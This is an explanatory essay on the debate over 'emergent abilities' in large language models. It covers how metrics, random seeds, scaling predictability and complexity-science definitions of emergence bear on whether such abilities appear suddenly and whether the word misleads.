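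Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, offer some support for Wei, but they compare models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text. On four harder benchmarks, including the examination questions of MMLU, models of every size scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold remained on the two benchmarks they rescored with continuous metrics. Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if it is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. But they also describe performance as climbing gradually once loss falls below the threshold, so their results are better evidence that abilities are absent at higher loss than that they appear suddenly.

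### Cho's definitions

In *Defining emergence* (2023), Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, tried to state exactly what a claim of sudden emergence requires. Cho begins with three quantities: x, which the researcher varies, such as the number of parameters; z, which covers chance influences on training that the researcher does not control; and y, which the researcher measures, such as accuracy. If f(x, z) is the result of one training run, then y is its average over z, written E_z f(x, z).

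Cho's *weak subjective emergence* requires a value x′ at which y changes faster than it does anywhere else, by a margin δ:

|E_z ∂f/∂x(x′, z)| > |E_z ∂f/∂x(x̃, z)| + δ, for every x̃ further than ε from x′.

In practice, a researcher trains several models at each size with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting parameters and often the order of its data. The researcher then averages the models' accuracy at each size, finds the largest change between neighbouring sizes, and checks that it is meaningfully larger than all the others.

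Cho calls this definition subjective because the researcher chooses nearly everything in it. The researcher could measure size by the number of parameters or by the number of bits they take up after compression, and success by accuracy or by a more lenient metric. The researcher also chooses δ, how much steeper the change must be, and ε, how wide a neighbourhood counts as a single jump. The definition is weak because one favourable set of choices is enough to satisfy it.

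*Strong subjective emergence* must hold under every transformation of x and y in a chosen set. Cho suggests monotonic transformations, which preserve order, such as repeatedly taking the logarithm of y. In the five-token example, suppose that the three values of p belong to three neighbouring model sizes. The exact-match score changes most between the two larger models, but its logarithm changes most between the two smaller ones. As written, Cho's definition allows the steepest point to move like this, as long as there is one under every transformation. The researcher must still choose the set of transformations, as well as a δ and an ε for each. Nothing will meet the definition if the set is very broad, and if it contains only one transformation, the strong definition is the same as the weak one.

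*Objective emergence* involves no such choices. Cho's example comes from work with Laura Graesser and Douwe Kiela on artificial agents that learn to communicate. The agents developed a shared, symmetric protocol only when there were three or more of them. The number of agents needs no rescaling, and communication either succeeds or fails. Cho adds that such constrained cases are generally less interesting.

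All three definitions concern only suddenness. A jump in score from 40 to 90 per cent can qualify even though the ability was never absent, and so can a jump that everyone expected. Because the formula uses absolute values, a sudden drop would also qualify.

### What an average over seeds can hide

Cho insists that researchers take z into account and finds it odd to look at a single training run. Later results show that the choice between averaging over z and taking the best or worst run is important, though it seemed rather minor to Cho.

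Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add, using 200 random seeds at each model size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that had not. As the models grew, the proportion of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped.

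Suppose three of ten training runs score 90 per cent and the rest score zero. The average is 27 per cent, which no run achieved, and it rises to 36 if one more run succeeds. By Cho's definition, an average that rises in such small steps shows no emergence, even though each model either has the skill or lacks it. A researcher who trains one model per size may see a jump only because the run at one size failed and the run at the next succeeded.

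The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of loss, so exact-match scoring alone does not explain them. Clusters also appeared when the researchers reset the last layer of a half-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5, with 80 different seeds and trained it further on a mixture that included some MMLU questions. In this experiment, however, the models in the failing cluster could not produce an answer in multiple-choice format, so the split partly reflected their ability to follow the format rather than their knowledge.

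These results challenge Schaeffer and colleagues because they include discontinuities that a smoother metric does not remove. They also challenge Wei, because they show that the size at which a single series of models jumps depends partly on chance. On the addition task, no run succeeded below a certain size, but most runs succeeded only at a much larger one.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size. On a task that required repeating a sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten at each of the two largest sizes did. The probability of the right answer rose sharply at a different point in training for each seed, on average earlier in larger models. The jump coincided with changes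 in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is strong evidence of an abrupt change inside a model, but the change occurs over training time, not model size.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent research focuses less on whether performance curves jump than on whether they can be predicted. Schaeffer, who led the mirage paper, worked with Schoelkopf and colleagues on *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which covers five families of models on multiple-choice benchmarks. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked computation closely for about 90 per cent of questions. When the researchers compared that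 answer with the other options, the figure fell to about 40 per cent. A larger model may give the right option a higher probability and still choose wrongly, because the probability of a wrong option has risen even more. The Brier score, which had smoothed away LaMDA's jumps, did not restore predictability, so a smooth curve is not necessarily predictable.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 showed five patterns: sudden breakthroughs, performance that worsened with scale, trends that reversed direction, fluctuation, and no trend. The pattern could also depend on the experimental setup. A test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, which differed in details such as the number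 of answer choices. Performance is thus often unpredictable even without sudden jumps, and the unpredictability may come from the setup rather than the task itself.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) summarize the evidence as showing that well-chosen metrics reduce such irregularities but do not eliminate them, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) takes the same view. Berti and colleagues, who consider a jump neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, also conclude that some discontinuities remain when the metric changes. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still introduced emergent abilities in the older sense, as abilities that appear suddenly beyond a certain scale, before noting that researchers dispute the suddenness.

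## The complexity-science standard, and whether the borrowed word misleads

The dispute over jumps is about whether test scores rise smoothly or abruptly. Krakauer and colleagues argue that no curve of test scores can show that an ability is emergent. The three researchers, all at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, want "emergence" to mean the same thing for language models as it does for fluids.

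In a language model, the parameters and activations correspond to the molecules. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Someone who calls a model's arithmetic emergent would need more than surprise or a sudden rise in the score; they would have to find a small set of variables inside the network and show that these predict its answers without the remaining detail.

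Krakauer and colleagues value a good higher-level description because it saves so much work. Engineers build bridges without quantum mechanics, and economists can predict recessions, if imperfectly, from unemployment and interest rates without following every worker. A benchmark score offers much less, since knowing that a model gets 80 per cent of additions right does not help anyone predict which ones it will get wrong.

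### Five conditions

Beyond this minimum, Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold.

| Condition | In plain words | Evidence they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description | Benchmark jumps in larger models, which do not show any reorganisation |
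| Criticality | The system reorganises rapidly or abruptly as some quantity changes | A change in how an image network encodes its data |
| Compression | The system makes use of compact internal summaries | OthelloGPT, a network trained on a board game |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements that it can combine to represent everything else | Units for abstract features in some transformers |
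| Generalisation | What the system learns on one task helps it to solve different ones | Language models that forecast physical systems without further training |

The list of conditions is looser than the minimum requirement. A model could meet the last condition just by doing well on unfamiliar tasks, but Krakauer and colleagues say elsewhere that outward performance is not enough. The conditions make more sense as kinds of supporting evidence, with the summary variables required in every case.

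The example of emergence that Krakauer and colleagues accept most readily comes from convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images, rather than from language models. As these networks grow, their error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Krakauer and colleagues do not count this pattern alone as emergence, because ordinary linear regression can also produce it. But in work still in preparation, Guth and Ménard found that the statistical structure of the network's weights changed at the peak of the error. Krakauer and colleagues call this an emergent capability because the improvement in performance came with a reorganisation inside the network.

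### Why training raises the burden of proof

Water molecules are nearly identical and follow simple rules, so the complexity of a whirlpool must come from their interactions. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which take in a lot of structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters individually to fit a vast amount of text. Any order in the model's behaviour might therefore have already been in the text.

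Knowledge-in systems can still be emergent. Krakauer and colleagues give bird flocks and Hopfield's memory network as examples. Birds evolved to keep their distance from their neighbours, match their direction and stay close to the group, and together these habits produce a flock that avoids obstacles. In both examples, scientists can describe the local mechanism and the global behaviour, and Krakauer and colleagues require both descriptions for language models.

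Krakauer and colleagues also compare language models with engineered devices. A calculator has an excellent higher-level description, since its users can ignore the circuits, but people rarely call it emergent because its designers built it to work that way. Nobody, by contrast, designed quartz to produce a voltage under pressure. Language models are harder to classify because developers train them towards a goal without specifying how to reach it. In the extreme case, a model might perform well by matching every detail of its environment, without a compact internal model. They conclude that the more information about the world language contains, the weaker claims of emergence become.

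This is a good reason to look inside the network, but perhaps not a reason to require it. Krakauer and colleagues themselves describe folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, as a successful effective theory, and people used it long before they knew anything about neurons. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2025) proposes sorting language models' behaviour into categories that explain performance across many tasks. If such categories reliably predicted what a model would do on a new task, they would be an effective theory in much the same way. The knowledge-in argument would still raise doubts about where the behaviour came from, but not about whether the description was compact and predictive.

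### Benchmark jumps and phase transitions

A fridge magnet loses its magnetism when heated past about 450 °C. Rizi explains that a single quantity, the magnetisation, summarises the alignment of about 10²³ microscopic magnets, and it falls to zero at the critical temperature. Physicists can confirm the transition in other ways, such as measuring how far one part of the material influences the rest.

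Krakauer and colleagues give several reasons a benchmark jump is different. It is unclear whether language models have distinct phases, and some jumps disappear under another metric. No one has shown that the jumps generally reflect a reorganisation of the whole network. Nobody would call it emergence when a computer program fails until its programmer adds the last missing loop and then works perfectly.

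They also object that temperature is one-dimensional, while "scale" stands for a huge number of interdependent parameters, pieces of text, or both. As stated, this is not quite convincing, because temperature also summarises a huge number of particle motions. A better objection is that samples of the same material at the same temperature behave alike, whereas models of the same size may not. GPT-3 and LaMDA improved at arithmetic at very different sizes, so parameter count is a poor summary variable.

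Even in physics, an abrupt change does not always mean a difference in kind. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives the example of a liquid, whose density drops abruptly when it boils. The liquid can also become a gas without any jump if its temperature and pressure follow a different path. McKenzie therefore considers liquid and gas different only in degree. Other materials, such as glasses, acquire new properties gradually as they cool.

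### OthelloGPT

The language-model research that comes closest to the standard concerns Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, only on sequences of legal moves. The training data for this network, OthelloGPT, did not include the state of the board, yet the researchers could work out the position of the discs from the network's activations.

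The board is a good example of coarse-graining. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend only on that position and whose turn it is, so a player who can see the board doesn't need to know the earlier moves. A network that tracks the board has learned a compact summary of the game's history that still predicts what can happen next. Krakauer and colleagues note that this claim has nothing to do with scale, since it did not depend on comparing small models with large ones.

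They call it only a possible example, for two reasons. A later study described the internal model as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules, which would make it less compact than it first appeared. They also see only weak evidence that the internal board enables the network to predict legal moves. This second judgment seems a little harsh, because Kenneth Li's team edited the internal board and reported that the predicted moves changed accordingly. But a successful edit does not fully show how the network normally gets from a position to a move.

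OthelloGPT also shows that the standard is ambiguous about who uses the summary. Engineers use pressure and density to summarize a fluid and predict its behavior, whereas OthelloGPT itself uses a summary, the Othello board, to predict a game. A network might have a neat model of its data even though researchers have no simple description of the network. Krakauer and colleagues count both kinds of summary as coarse-graining, and they regard a system's own use of its summaries as the strongest evidence of emergence through compression.

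### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues separately argue that language models "at best" show emergent capability rather than intelligence. They define intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems, or doing "more with less". Physicists did this when they took the inverse square law from gravity and applied it by analogy to electric forces and sound. A calculator falls short of the definition because it cannot adapt its many efficient methods for arithmetic to anything else.

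The comparison with calculators is too strong. Berti and colleagues describe research on language models that solve analogies between words and between strings of letters, which calculators don't do. The definition is harder to test, because it depends on how efficiently a system solves problems as well as which ones it can solve, and even an impressive correct answer doesn't show how efficiently the system reached it.

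Krakauer and colleagues also describe research in which monkeys and people learned hidden patterns by trial and error. People who heard an explanation could form the corresponding structure of brain activity within minutes. According to the paper, nobody has demonstrated the equivalent in a language model. Models already follow new instructions immediately through in-context learning, so researchers would still have to show a change in internal organisation.

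### A survey that adopted the standard

Krakauer and colleagues cited the 2025 survey by Berti and colleagues to illustrate how the literature had lost Anderson's argument about effective theories. In a later version, which cites work from 2026, Berti and colleagues adopt their critics' criterion. They now ask whether a compact circuit (a part of the network with an identifiable job) tracks an ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether one can then ignore the individual weights. They report that researchers have begun to gather such evidence for a few, but that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested.

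One of their best examples is a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues of simple patterns such as ABA and ABB, where the letters stand for arbitrary words or symbols. Some components in the early layers convert each item into an abstract variable, A or B. Components in the middle layers predict the next variable, and those in later layers turn it back into the right word. A decoder could identify the variable with more than 98 per cent accuracy, even for items it had not been trained on. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in models from three families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and used causal tests to check that the components mattered.

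This is close to what Krakauer and colleagues want, because two variables stand in for many possible words. To fully meet their standard, those variables must also predict the model's answers without the remaining detail. Four versions of GPT-2, all with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, lacked a robust form of the first stage and did badly on the task. Berti and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanism appears only above some threshold of size or training data, but the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of training data.

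Chen and colleagues (2024) found that models doing arithmetic represent intermediate results digit by digit, with an important change around the tenth layer. The models had more trouble with longer calculations, perhaps because they lost some of this information. For arithmetic, at least, researchers have candidates for the internal variables that the scale-based definition of emergence does not require.

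Berti and colleagues do not apply their new standard consistently. Although they deny that emergence requires a jump, they introduce emergent abilities by analogy with phase transitions and describe them as appearing abruptly. They also suggest treating orders of magnitude in parameters and computation as Anderson's levels of complexity, but a model ten times larger is a new level in Anderson's sense only if new concepts are needed to describe it.

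### Emergence in every neural network

Some defenders of the word think Krakauer and colleagues use the wrong standard. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in the full sense because they belong to the whole network and nobody can deduce them from its parts. For example, a network may recognise cats even though no single neuron in it does. Havlík regards sudden jumps and the absence of explicit training as features that may accompany emergence but shouldn't serve as rival definitions of it. He points out that if developers had built only large models, those models would have had the same abilities, even though nobody could have defined emergence by comparison with small ones.

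Havlík draws on the philosopher Mark Bedau's account of weak emergence, in which the only way to find out what a system will do is to simulate it. Neural networks are hard to predict from their parts. Havlík cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have as much effect as re-randomizing all of them.

But a system may be impossible to predict without simulation because it has no simpler description. So even if Havlík's argument succeeds, it does not establish that a network has the summary variables that Krakauer and colleagues require. He also doubts, probably rightly, that anyone could deduce from the activity of each neuron that a network can generalise, but Krakauer and colleagues do not require that deduction.

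Thomas Woodside makes a similar case in a 2024 explainer for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A car's designers know how its parts work together, but a language model's developers design only its basic structure and training algorithm. They don't program in facts, such as that apples grow on trees. Woodside concludes that every ability of a neural network is emergent in the older sense. This use of the word is reasonable, but it makes "emergent ability" mean the same as "ability".

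Rogers and Luccioni accept that emergence in the philosophical sense applies to language models, but add that it applies equally to a small network that sorts text into positive and negative, so it is no reason to treat large models as special. They say it applies because researchers cannot yet account for the information in a network by examining its weights. Better tools might therefore make this emergence disappear, whereas Krakauer and colleagues need such tools to establish that emergence exists at all.

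### A correction or another definition

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that emergence has no single accepted definition, but they say there is wide agreement that it requires a compressed, predictive description. Rizi takes much the same view but complains that scientists have not agreed on how to define or observe emergence. He compares scientists who use the word to an art teacher in a Persian story who cannot draw a horse's hooves and so hides them in tall grass.

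The agreement is narrower than Krakauer and colleagues suggest. McKenzie, a physicist, also finds no consensus, and defines an emergent property as one that the whole system has and its parts lack. He excludes properties that merely add up, such as mass, which answers the earlier objection about a brain weighing more than a kilogram. He treats effective theories as an important way to study emergence, but not as part of its definition. He also suggests that cases of emergence may be like Wittgenstein's example of games, which resemble one another in various ways without all sharing one feature.

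By McKenzie's definition, a language model's arithmetic is emergent because no single parameter can add. A calculator's arithmetic would also be emergent, since none of its components can add alone. McKenzie also accepts the scale-based usage and considers the comparison with a phase transition more than a metaphor, although he warns that a discontinuity need not produce anything new. He also reports that Krakauer and colleagues believe language models have emergent capabilities, when they actually call the evidence provocative but incomplete.

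The strict standard is one more definition of emergence and doesn't bind everyone who uses the word. It does support a criticism of researchers who cite Anderson or compare a benchmark to boiling water, because they borrow the authority of physics without supplying the higher-level description that makes the physics useful. A researcher who claims only that small models lack an ability and large ones have it doesn't need such a description. Wei and colleagues define the word in this narrow way but trace the general idea to Anderson, so the criticism applies more to that connection than to their measurements.

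### Harm and usefulness

There is some evidence that the word has confused the public, but not much. CSET gives two prominent examples. The television programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", although no scientific definition of emergence involves models teaching themselves. The science committee of the US House of Representatives later erred in the opposite direction, writing that because of the mirage paper, the work on emergent abilities had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". But Schaeffer and colleagues had not ruled out emergent abilities, and Wei and colleagues had already warned that harsh metrics could disguise gradual improvement. Neither example shows how common such mistakes are, or whether they affected any decision.

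Rogers and Luccioni allege more serious harm. They argue that talk of emergent properties, together with claims that language models are robust, makes theories of language, society and thought seem irrelevant. They say it also suggests that developers cannot, or need not, specify when a model is safe to use. Companies might then deploy models without evidence that they work for languages or groups of people that are scarce in the training data. This is plausible, but Rogers and Luccioni offer no evidence that the word itself has had this effect, and companies have other reasons to release products without detailed specifications.

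Talk of emergence can also lead to calls for more testing. CSET argues for better prediction and measurement because models may develop unforeseen abilities, and one that suddenly learned to exploit serious software flaws would leave people little time to prepare. Smooth metrics help only if someone has thought to measure the right ability. Even then, a simple prompt change, such as asking a model to think step by step, can greatly improve its results after training. In 2021, participants in Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting competition badly underestimated how well models would do on certain tasks a year later, although their next forecasts were much more accurate.

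For this purpose, the strict standard would be a poor replacement for the looser usage. A model could acquire a dangerous and unexpected skill long before anyone found the internal variables behind it. "Unforeseen" would convey the warning as well as "emergent" does, and would make clear that the developers failed to predict the skill.
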